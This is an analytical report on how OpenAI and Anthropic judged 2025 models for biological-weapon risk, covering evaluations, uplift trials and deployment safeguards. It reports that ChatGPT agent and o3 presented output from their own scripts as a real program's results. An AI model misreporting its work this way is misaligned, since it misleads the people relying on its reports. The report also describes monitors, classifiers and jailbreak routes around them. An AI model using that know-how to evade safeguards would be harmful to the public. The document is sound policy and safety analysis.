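These were the first models that OpenAI judged under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which it had published the day before. The Safety Advisory Group found them below High in all three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The new framework had no Medium rating, but OpenAI described the biological risk in the terms it had used for Medium. It also repeated its February warning that its models were on the cusp of helping novices.

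On the long written questions, the helpful-only versions of both models scored above 20% at all five stages. OpenAI said the test was close to saturation and that these versions seemed able to bring together the relevant information for every stage. The released versions consistently refused the operational planning steps.

Both models scored above 63% on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, higher than about four in five of the PhD scientists who had taken it. Neither reached the consensus score of 80%, which is calculated by using the experts' most common answer to each question. A model that falls short of the consensus score can still outscore most of the individual specialists a novice might ask for help.

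Browsing raised o3's score on this test by seven points but did not change o4-mini's. The questions had never been published, so o3 probably gained by finding relevant background and applying it. Some of o3's rise in scores therefore came from web access, which makes it harder to credit the whole rise to reasoning training.

Both models beat the human average of 40% on the virology questions, but so did GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low. Beating that average is therefore very weak evidence that a model has reached High.

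The evidence in the April card was also narrower than in the February card. OpenAI reported four biology tests, but no exercise on novel threats and no expert opinion on how much the models would help a novice. It gave the American and British AI institutes early access for biological testing, but the card contains none of their biology results.

### The case for a rating below High

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* disputed OpenAI's conclusion that o3 was below High. It argued that o3's scores seemed to suggest dangerous biological capabilities and certainly didn't rule them out. It also pointed out that OpenAI never explained how it got from the scores to its conclusion, or what result would have changed that conclusion.

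In its criticism, AI Lab Watch slightly overstated the scores when it wrote that o3 matched or substantially beat the human experts on every test except the first, the long written questions. The model was well short of the experts' consensus on tacit knowledge, and only one version of it reached the median on ProtocolQA, with a score that OpenAI later withdrew.

ProtocolQA was the best evidence OpenAI had for a rating below High. It requires written answers, its questions resemble real laboratory problems, and the models did worse than a typical scientist. But a model that was nearly as good as a typical scientist, and available at any hour, might still be a great help to a novice. The card gives no score below which a model would be too unreliable to help a novice.

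Later results made the rating harder to defend. SecureBio, which wrote the virology questions, tested o3 again on three harder sets and compared it with human experts who answered questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI published the scores in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025.

| SecureBio test | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Practical knowledge for work with human pathogens | 58.3% | 30.8% |
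| Practical help with molecular biology | 49.2% | 32.4% |

The difference between o3 and the experts is far clearer on the harder virology test than on the version in the April card. SecureBio also found that GPT-5's main reasoning model was broadly similar to o3 in capability, and o3 still had the highest score of any OpenAI model on the tacit knowledge test. Yet OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, so either o3 was already at the threshold in April, or GPT-5 was still below it and OpenAI was being cautious.

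These written tests don't show that o3 could guide a beginner through laboratory work. The April results supported OpenAI's statement that o3 was near the threshold, but they could not show whether the model was above or below it. OpenAI had no automatic rule for unresolved cases, so it had to use its judgement.

That judgement later affected OpenAI's August 2025 release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone could download and modify. Wallace and colleagues trained a version of it to be as capable as possible in biology and compared it with o3. The modified model was weaker than o3 on most of OpenAI's biology tests, which helped persuade the company that the release was safe. If OpenAI had rated o3 too low, the comparison would have been less reassuring.

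### Safeguards before the threshold

OpenAI had rated o3 below High, so the framework did not require a report on the model's safeguards, but the company strengthened them anyway. Training a model to refuse was not enough, because deep research gave safe responses only 93% of the time on a standard academic test of attempts to get round refusals, compared with 99% for o1.

For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI added a monitor for biological and chemical risk, a separate reasoning model that checks conversations against safety rules and can block a response. OpenAI tested it on 309 conversations that red teamers had flagged as unsafe during about 1,000 hours of work on biological risk. The monitor would have blocked 305 of them (98.7%).

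This figure is the share of known unsafe conversations that the monitor caught in a simulation, not the share of all misuse attempts that it would stop. The test could include only conversations that the red teamers had recognised as unsafe. Even if these were a random sample of dangerous requests, four misses out of 309 would be consistent with a true miss rate of about 0.4% to 3.3%. OpenAI gave no figure for how often the monitor blocked legitimate questions, which matters because a monitor that blocked everything would score 100%.

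The simulation also didn't account for people who reword a blocked request and try again. OpenAI said that it relied on human monitoring to deal with them. The 98.7% figure was well below the standard that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. He said that even 99% would not be sufficient and that the company needed "near perfection", with people ready to act quickly on whatever the automated systems missed.

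OpenAI later said that running protections such as this monitor on models below High had helped it improve the technology and fix problems in its human review process.

### The June 2025 forecast

On 18 June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said the company expected its upcoming models to reach High. It gave no date, but Heidecke told Axios that OpenAI expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach that level. The concern was that novices would be able to reproduce threats that experts already understood. Heidecke said models were not yet creating entirely new threats.

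OpenAI said it would not wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It planned to refuse openly harmful requests and give general answers to ambiguous ones, such as questions about virology experiments. These answers would offer experts some useful insight without the step-by-step detail a novice would need. Automated monitors would block suspicious responses, and human reviewers could suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, contact the police.

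Testing these protections was difficult because few people could both defeat a model's safeguards and judge whether its answers about biology were dangerous. For its most demanding tests, OpenAI paired professional red teamers with biologists. OpenAI also planned to give vetted institutions access to more helpful models, so that the restrictions would not hold back research on treatments and diagnostics.

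OpenAI said that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and could not definitively predict misuse. It was still investing in laboratory studies of whether novices do better at harmless practical tasks with a model's help, and had no results to report.

The forecast came true within a month, when OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High without first proving that the model helped novices. OpenAI could apply the High safeguards to a new model without that proof, so it had been predicting its own decision.

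## February to May 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and the move to ASL-3

OpenAI relied on judgement when it placed o3 below High. For such cases, Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was safely below a risk threshold.

Anthropic applied this rule to two releases and reached different conclusions. On 24 February 2025, it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2, its baseline protections. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3, although it had not found that the model had crossed the threshold.

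### Claude 3.7 Sonnet stays at ASL-2

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first reasoning model. Users could switch on an "extended thinking" mode, which Anthropic had trained by reinforcement learning, or leave it off for quicker answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the company tested six versions of the model, including two without refusal training. Some versions did better in biology and others in cybersecurity, so Anthropic gave its decision-makers the highest scores any version reached.

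Anthropic had to decide whether the model was safely below CBRN-3, the threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its automated tests were mostly inconclusive.

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result | Anthropic's cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology task | 69.7% | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in |
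| SecureBio's virology test, with images | Above the human baseline | Expert level in every subfield |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 17 | At least as good as experts on 27 |
| Four sets from LAB-Bench | Slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human level or better on all four |

In the long-form task, the model works as an agent on a large virology project with 13 parts, which cover the overall workflow and the laboratory protocols. Its score of 69.7% fell between the two cutoffs, so the result was inconclusive. The virology test could not rule out ASL-3 either, because the model had beaten the human baseline, as had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training. Anthropic also decided that LAB-Bench, the FutureHouse collection that includes ProtocolQA, was saturated and could no longer rule anything out.

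Only the results on the weapons questions clearly supported ASL-2. But experts graded those answers by hand, and Anthropic warned that this made the scores vary. The graders often found that extended thinking had not improved an answer, an early sign that reasoning might not explain all of the models' progress.

The case for ASL-2 therefore depended on tests involving people. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the model over three days. They found it sometimes more accurate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it still made critical errors that would have prevented real-world success. Anthropic also ran two trials in which people planned a biological weapon with the model's help, and every plan contained a critical failure.

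The decision on Claude 3.7 Sonnet took longer than usual because the first results were hard to interpret. One Anthropic team tests a model and writes a report, and a second team criticises it; this time they went through several rounds. The company concluded that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, but saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". Both statements can be true, because the next model could be much better, but they suggest that Anthropic did not think its models could improve much more before reaching the threshold.

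### How the uplift trial worked

The planning trials were the closest Anthropic came to testing what its threshold describes. Each participant wrote a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, participants had 12 hours over two days. Anthropic ran one trial with its own employees and another with people recruited through the contractor Sepal. For the May models, it recruited outside participants through Sepal and another contractor, Mercor, in groups of 8 to 10, and gave them up to two days.

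This design addressed the critics' objection that OpenAI had not tested o1-preview with novices. Such trials were rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and had an entry only for Anthropic. OpenAI had used GPT-4, a much older model, in its trial with biologists and students.

Like most uplift trials, it measured only planning, not whether participants could do the laboratory work or get the materials.

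Anthropic had decided in advance that an average score of 80% among people using Claude 3.7 Sonnet would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, while a score below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. The Sepal participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it. Anthropic's employees averaged 27% and 57%. In both trials, people with the model scored about 2.1 times as high as people without it.

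One employee scored 91% with the model's help, well above the 80% bar. But even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. A rubric score is not a probability of success, because someone can earn most of the marks and still get an essential step wrong. An average of 80% might not mean that anyone in the group had a workable plan.

Anthropic ran these trials on an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and did not repeat them on the released version. Instead, it checked that the released version's automated test scores were within the range of the earlier version's. This was reasonable for two versions of the same model, but it relied on the automated tests to detect any change that would matter to a human user.

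### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

In May, Anthropic repeated the trial with two new reasoning models, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the results of all the trials.

| Model and participants | Internet only | With the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sepal participants | 24% | 50% | About 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic employees | 27% | 57% | About 2.1 |
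| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.53 |

On these figures, Sonnet 4 helped people less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had, and Opus 4 helped only a little more. But Deloitte had changed its rubric between the two rounds. Under the new rubric, Anthropic put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio at 1.53 instead of 2.1, which made Sonnet 4 slightly more helpful than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 much more helpful than both.

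Every participant's plan still contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4. However, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) reported that people with the Claude 4 models had made substantially fewer critical mistakes than the control group.

### The limits of 2.8 and 5

Anthropic judged the ratios against two limits from its own analysis of the threat. It considered the risk acceptable if people did up to 2.8 times as well with the model as without it, and judged that the model would add significant risk if they did at least five times as well. Anthropic did not publish the analysis, so outsiders cannot check why it chose these numbers.

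The limits originally applied to a real-world trial, which would also test practical skill, access to materials and persistence. Anthropic called it conservative to use similar limits for a written planning exercise. That is true if a model helps more with planning than with the rest of the work. If it helped mainly with troubleshooting failed experiments, a planning trial would miss much of that benefit and the limits would be too lenient.

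The control group scored 25%, so the lower limit of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%. The group with Opus 4 scored 63%, seven points lower. The upper limit of 5 corresponds to an impossible score of 125%, and perfect plans from every participant would have given a ratio of 4. A model could reach the upper limit only if the control group scored 20% or less, which no control group in these trials did.

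In May, Anthropic gave an alternative to the upper limit, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define the term. If it means the difference between the two groups' scores, the group with the model would have needed 105%, which is also impossible, so the trial could never have shown that a model was dangerous. If it means an average score of 80%, the bar set in advance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model could reach it, but that score would be only 3.2 times the control group's, a much lower bar than the ratio of 5.

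The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, and the Opus 4 group had still scored 63%, the ratio would have been 2.86, above the lower limit. With 8 to 10 people in a group, one or two weaker plans could lower the average by three points.

Anthropic reported average scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for the Opus 4 group, but the system card does not define the ±. If it is the standard deviation, which describes the spread of individual scores, then with nine people in each group, the uncertainty in each average (its standard error) would be 13 divided by the square root of nine, or about 4.3 points. That would be 17% of the control group's average and 7% of the Opus 4 group's. Combined, these would give an uncertainty of about 19% in the ratio of the Opus 4 group's average to the control group's, and a 95%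 confidence interval for that ratio of about 1.75 to 3.6.

That interval includes 2.8, so the trial was consistent both with a level of help that Anthropic considered acceptable and with one that it did not. The other common meanings of ± would make the interval wider. It would run from about 1.4 to 4.4 if the figures were 95% margins of error, and from about 0.8 to 7.5 if they were standard errors, in which case the trial could not have shown that the model helped.

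If the ± is a standard deviation, the same calculation gives an interval of about 1.15 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70, all of it below the limit of 2.8. On the same assumption, the 21-point gap between the people using Opus 4 and those using Sonnet 4 would be larger than chance could easily explain. The trial was too small to show whether Opus 4 was above or below the limit, but it does support treating the two models differently.

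Besides statistical error, the change of rubric was a problem. It lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio by nearly 0.6, about twice the distance between Opus 4's ratio and the limit of 2.8. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5. It might not have done so, and the new rubric may well be better. But the limit stayed the same when the rubric changed, so whether a model passed could depend on how Deloitte allocated the marks.

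Anthropic described the ratio of 2.53 as close enough to the limit that the company could not rule out ASL-3. This was the right reading, given how uncertain the ratio was.

### Opus 4's other results

Opus 4 was better than earlier Claude models at carrying out long tasks, but not at answering questions about biological weapons.

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Comparison |
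|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Below 0.5 rules ASL-3 out, above 0.8 rules it in |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.72 | Same cutoffs |
| SecureBio's virology test | Above the experts | Above the experts, below 3.7 | Highest of the three | Expert average 22.1% |
| Weapons questions better than experts | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Cutoff of 27 |

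Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first long-form task, above the 0.8 cutoff that was supposed to rule ASL-3 in. Anthropic said only that the scores had increased its concern. It regarded most of its tests as ways of ruling a threshold out and thought that ruling one in would typically take a human trial. This was a sensible view of what a single test can show, but it meant that a score above the cutoff was not enough to rule ASL-3 in.

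Anthropic also took the best of five attempts for the first task, and the second score was a "pass@5", which normally counts a success if any of five attempts works. A novice might not know which of the five answers to trust. Anthropic made this point about a different test, on unusual problems in harmless biology, where it preferred the average score because an attacker could not check which answers were correct. By the same argument, the long-form scores probably overstate how much a novice would gain, although they suit a cautious attempt to rule a threshold out.

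Most of the improvement on the long-form tasks came from designing genetic sequences, which a model can do entirely on a computer. Much less came from designing laboratory protocols, which is closer to what a beginner would have to do by hand. Surprisingly, the final versions with safety training scored higher than the helpful-only versions on the first task. Refusals had evidently not stopped the safety-trained versions from doing this work, and a helpful-only model does not always show a system's full capability.

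These scores can't be compared with the 69.7% that Anthropic reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. That figure is higher than both of Sonnet 4's scores, yet the May card describes Sonnet 4 as better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both tasks. Anthropic must have changed the task or the scoring, but it did not explain how.

The cutoff for SecureBio's virology test changed too. In February it required expert-level performance in every subfield, but in May a model only had to match the experts' average of 22.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached that score, so the test could not distinguish a model that Anthropic considered safe under ASL-2 from one that it did not, and Anthropic called the test saturated.

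Opus 4 matched or beat humans on three of the four LAB-Bench sets but did much worse than they did at interpreting scientific figures. It technically fell below the cutoff, which required human-level scores on all four. This gave little reassurance, because Anthropic had already decided in February that LAB-Bench could not rule out ASL-3. Another test measured whether a model could design DNA that commercial suppliers' screening would miss, and no model completed the whole task.

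The Deloitte specialists saw substantially more risk from Opus 4 in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but found that the model still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried before.

Anthropic was more confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level of protection, which its policy linked to substantial help for state weapons programmes. An expert in bioengineering and biosecurity who spent two days discussing novel threats with the model found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet without refusals and unlikely to help specialists to a worrying degree. All the Claude models scored clearly below the cutoff on four of six computational biology tasks. Models could partly solve some tasks by finding published answers, which inflated a few scores.

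All of this evidence was about biology, because Anthropic left chemical testing to the British and American government institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested the models for nuclear and radiological risks. It shared only general measures and guidance with Anthropic, which does not publish the results.

### Why Anthropic applied ASL-3

Anthropic decided to use ASL-3 for its next top model before it could show that the model needed it. In its report on the new protections, Anthropic said it made this decision after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice in running them.

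Anthropic moved to ASL-3 because the tests of Opus 4 failed to show that the protections were unnecessary, not because a particular result triggered the move. Opus 4 was clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at some of the relevant tasks, its uplift result was close to the limit, and the specialists were more worried than before. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue that the model was safely below CBRN-3.

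Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 was less voluntary than the company made it sound. It called the decision "precautionary" and "provisional", and pointed out in the announcement that its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. But under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which had come into force eight days earlier, ASL-3 was mandatory once the company had acknowledged that it could not show Opus 4 to be safely below the threshold. In the same document, Anthropic anticipated long periods in which a model might not be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company could not rule out the risk.

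In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that the company's modelling suggested "this might be possible". Kaplan added that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was too close to rule the risk out. The system card supports this more cautious statement better than the first, since no participant in the trial produced a plan without critical failures.

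Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questioned whether the tests supported the decision, and critics could reasonably ask for more evidence. The tests did support the narrow claim that Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 enabled novices to make weapons, a claim the tests would not have supported.

There was also a practical argument for acting on weak evidence. ASL-3 would use some computing power and annoy some customers whose legitimate questions it blocked, but waiting for proof could lead to enormous harm if Opus 4 was dangerous. Whether the precaution was worthwhile depended on how likely the danger was and how much useful work the protections would prevent, and Anthropic had no good estimate of how likely the danger was.

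Anthropic said that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might return it to ASL-2, but in September 2025 it still gave the same justification for the model's ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". The company's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high.

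### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 and under the same policy, but concluded that it did not need ASL-3. Its uplift ratio was well below 2.8 and only slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's restated 1.53. The Deloitte specialists found it similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. It also did no better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the weapons questions or SecureBio's virology test. Both new models had reasoning training, so that training alone cannot explain the gap between them.

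This was a fair argument that Sonnet 4 resembled a model Anthropic had already cleared, but a weaker argument that Sonnet 4 was safely below the threshold, as the policy required. Anthropic said that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in level, but its long-form virology scores of 0.55 and 0.635 did not show that it was safely below the threshold, because both were between the cutoffs, where the result is supposed to be inconclusive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model used for comparison, had itself been a difficult case.

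In the uplift trial, Anthropic tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released, so the ratio of 1.70 may be too low. The company planned more work but did not expect it to change the decision. To exceed the limit of 2.8, the released model would have had to raise the average score from 42% to above 70%. Anthropic was therefore probably right that Sonnet 4 was below the limit, even if it had not shown this as carefully as its policy seemed to require.

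### How the ASL-3 safeguards worked

Classifiers were the main new safeguard against misuse of Opus 4. They check users' messages and Claude's answers, and can block an answer while Claude is producing it. To train them, Anthropic described which uses were prohibited, which were clearly acceptable, and which were legitimate but close to prohibited ones. It then had a language model generate examples of each.

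The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic was concentrating on those that might cause a pandemic, and was not trying to block help with every weapon that could kill people. The company expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worried most about universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get a model to answer almost any forbidden question in an area. It did not aim to block isolated facts that anyone could look up.

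Anthropic added further layers in case the classifiers failed:

- Slower and more powerful monitoring systems checked conversations afterwards. They could not stop an answer but could reveal that someone had found a way past the classifiers.
- Outside researchers could earn between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and contractors looked for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.
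- Anthropic could retrain the classifiers on examples of a new attack, often within ten days.
- Organisations with a legitimate need, such as research groups, could apply for an exemption from some of the blocking. Anthropic checked who they were, how secure their systems were and whether they had followed its rules.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) presents the evidence that these measures worked. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier set of classifiers on the first of eight forbidden questions, but only four got past them on all eight. Those four took about 50 hours on average, and the answers they obtained usually contained less detail than the same model gave without safeguards.

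This shows that the classifiers made misuse much harder for skilled people, but the challenge did not test the system that protected Opus 4. It used questions about chemical weapons, which the released classifiers did not cover. The released classifiers were also smaller, and Anthropic had set them to block fewer legitimate requests. In automated tests, the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. As with OpenAI's monitor for o3, that figure applies to known kinds of attack and is little evidence of how well the classifiers would block new ones.

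Anthropic ran another planning trial to see how useful a jailbroken model would be. It divided 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience into three equal groups. One had only the internet, one had a model without safeguards, and one had a protected model and a working jailbreak. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group scored about the same as the internet group, even though Anthropic had given it an extra day because of technical problems. With eight people per group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned that other jailbreaks might degrade the model's answers less.

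The safeguards hindered legitimate users. For 72.3% of the questions in SecureBio's virology test, the classifiers blocked either the question or the answer. Anthropic presented this as evidence of good coverage, but SecureBio had left clearly hazardous information out of the test, and many of its questions resemble problems that working virologists face. A researcher without an exemption could therefore expect the classifiers to block ordinary questions quite often.

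Anthropic estimated that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It considered this acceptable because a novice who needed help for months would keep losing access.

That reasoning depends on how long a novice needs the model. In the uplift trial, participants with Opus 4 wrote much better plans than the control group in no more than two days, so someone might use a brief gap in the safeguards to write a plan and then carry it out without the model. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility and said it could not confidently judge how likely it was. It thought people would benefit far more from continued advice, which seems plausible for work that often goes wrong. But the company had tested only planning with Opus 4, so it had not measured how much help people would need after the planning stage.

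Anyone who stole the weights would bypass all these measures and have something like the unprotected model in the uplift trial. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent this. Employees needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to access the weights, and their access expired automatically. The company also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the files are very large, copying them out would take a long time, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft.

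These controls were meant to stop criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most other non-state attackers, but not a government that targeted Anthropic specifically or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, a term that covered any employee who had or could request access to the systems processing the weights. These employees were the best placed to steal the model, although the requirement for a second person's approval would still have made theft harder for them.

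## July and August 2025: ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 are treated as High

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, a month after forecasting that its next models would reach High. It treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, which it had never done for a product before, and did the same for GPT-5 on 7 August. OpenAI had no proof that either model could help a novice make a weapon, and on most tests neither did much better than o3, which the company had placed below High in April.

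ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it combined deep research with Operator, an earlier product that could click and type in a web browser on a remote computer. OpenAI also gave it a terminal for running code, with limited network access, and let users connect it to their own files. These additions mostly changed what the model could look up and do, so any new risk was likely to come from those abilities.

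### Small steps towards the threshold

OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the threshold for High. But its previous models had been close to that threshold, and the agent was an incremental improvement on them. OpenAI argued that recent gains might each look minor but could together move a model past the threshold. It therefore applied the safeguards for High as a precaution.

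This argument guards against a real mistake, since a developer that compares each model only with its predecessor will keep finding small differences and may never notice how large the total has become. But it doesn't show which step reaches the High threshold. OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp in February and again in April, so the same reasoning would have supported a High rating for o3. OpenAI did not explain why the agent was different.

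A High rating also no longer prevented a release, so rating a model High by mistake would mean extra work and some blocked questions, but not necessarily a cancelled product.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, sounded more certain than the system card. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, quoted him as writing that the idea that models only provide what a search engine could find "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today". Barak argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on how few people have the knowledge and laboratory skills. An agent without safeguards could narrow the gap in knowledge, but users would still need the laboratory skills, which OpenAI had cited when it rated o1 below High.

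### Little change on most tests

OpenAI's own question sets showed almost no jump.

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | Above 20% at all five stages | o3 with browsing also scored above 20% at every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting | No higher than earlier models | Even GPT-4o beat the human average of 40% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | Highest of any model | Still below the median scientist's 42% |
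| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Between 63% and 80% | All the other models in the comparison were in the same range |

SecureBio, which wrote the virology questions, looked for differences that these averages might not show. Eight of its staff tested a helpful-only version of the agent by hand. They gave it ten virology questions that o3 had always answered correctly and 15 that o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten attempts. The agent answered the easier questions correctly and failed the hard ones, as o3 had.

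SecureBio tried the same approach with its tests on human pathogens and molecular biology, but the product seemed to change during testing. The agent stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds, and it scored below o3. Those results probably understate what it could do.

### Better at finding and combining sources

The agent did better when a task depended on reading widely. World-Class Biology is a SecureBio test based on problems that very experienced biologists thought only a few scientists could solve. SecureBio picked ten questions that o3 usually got wrong and that required a thorough literature search, for example because the answer appeared in only one publication. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs.

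If the agent had been no better than o3 on these ten questions, it would have got four or more right at most about 5% of the time. The gain is therefore probably real, but SecureBio had chosen questions that suited the agent's new abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3 scored 44.1% on the full test, much better than it did on these ten questions, so they are a poor guide to the overall gap between the two models.

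Results on computer tasks were mixed:

- The agent wrote code for a common DNA design task almost perfectly, but a helpful-only version of o3 also got a perfect score on this task.
- It completed part of a simulated acquisition task and avoided an error that had tended to stop earlier models.
- It could not install a biological design program, so it wrote its own scripts and presented their output as the program's real results. o3 had also done this after similar failures.

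Two SecureBio virologists, who had six and ten years of laboratory experience with dangerous human viruses, spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They found its citations and links more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. It could also handle background knowledge, experimental design, protocols and practical advice in a single request.

SecureBio concluded that the agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that gained little from combining sources and better on tasks that gained a lot. SecureBio thought this gave the agent some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be particularly useful to someone who meant harm. This is the best evidence that the agent was more dangerous than o3, and it is consistent with what OpenAI had added to the model.

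How much it counts towards High is less clear. A novice could have found many of the same publications with the search engines of 2021, the baseline in OpenAI's framework, but might not have known what to search for or how the findings fit together. None of these tests measured how much the agent reduced those difficulties.

OpenAI also brought back the Signature Science specialists who had tested o1 and deep research on novel weapons. They again found that the model gave no significant help in designing threats that were new, feasible and dangerous. For the two earlier models, OpenAI had reported that none of the scenarios reached High or Critical. In July it said only that none reached Critical and did not publish how many, if any, reached High.

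### Expert opinions on help to novices

Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only agent and filled in a survey. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It performed about as well as a specialist at tasks such as retrieving protocols and troubleshooting. It was weaker at operating software, partly because of technical glitches and incomplete responses.

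The experts thought the agent could substantially help some users and might reduce days of research to minutes. Graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement would benefit most. An undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical skills. The agent also gave incorrect details that could set back even a partly experienced person by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

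The novice in OpenAI's threshold is closer to the undergraduate than to the experienced graduate student, so these findings don't clearly support a High rating. They don't rule it out either, because a novice set back by several months could still succeed, and OpenAI's definition of High sets no time limit. The experts thought the real threat came from a resourceful novice who was willing to persist.

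### The safeguards for High

OpenAI worked with outside experts to map the steps someone might take to acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. It looked for steps where AI could help a great deal and where failure would stop or significantly delay an attacker. It concluded that an attacker would have to keep using the model for weeks or months. The safeguards also cover helping experts with known threats, which the High threshold does not include but the consulted experts considered a concern.

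OpenAI then sorted biological content into three categories and trained the agent to treat them differently.

| Category | What it covers | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use | Refuse |
| High-risk dual use | Substantial help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying an agent that can replicate itself, even for medical research | Give no detailed, practical help |
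| Low-risk dual use | General scientific explanations | Answer |

Two automated systems check every conversation in case this training fails. A fast classifier first flags anything related to biology. A slower reasoning model then categorizes the response and determines whether the user may see it. These checks cover the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answer.

OpenAI had announced account bans in June, and it also tried to stop banned users from returning under new accounts. It set up a team to fix new jailbreaks quickly and a programme that pays selected researchers to find them. It was also building its planned "trusted access" programme for vetted customers, who would get detailed answers about dual-use research but no help with weapons.

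Every layer made errors in tests. When red teamers with relevant PhDs tried to get dangerous answers, the agent responded safely 88% of the time with its training alone, compared with 78% for o4-mini. The first classifier caught 96% of biology-related content. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the second system caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless.

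These examples included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor, so 84% probably understates how well it works in ordinary use. But it is still far below the "near perfection" that OpenAI's head of safety systems called for in a June interview with Axios. OpenAI was relying on the layers to make up for one another's failures.

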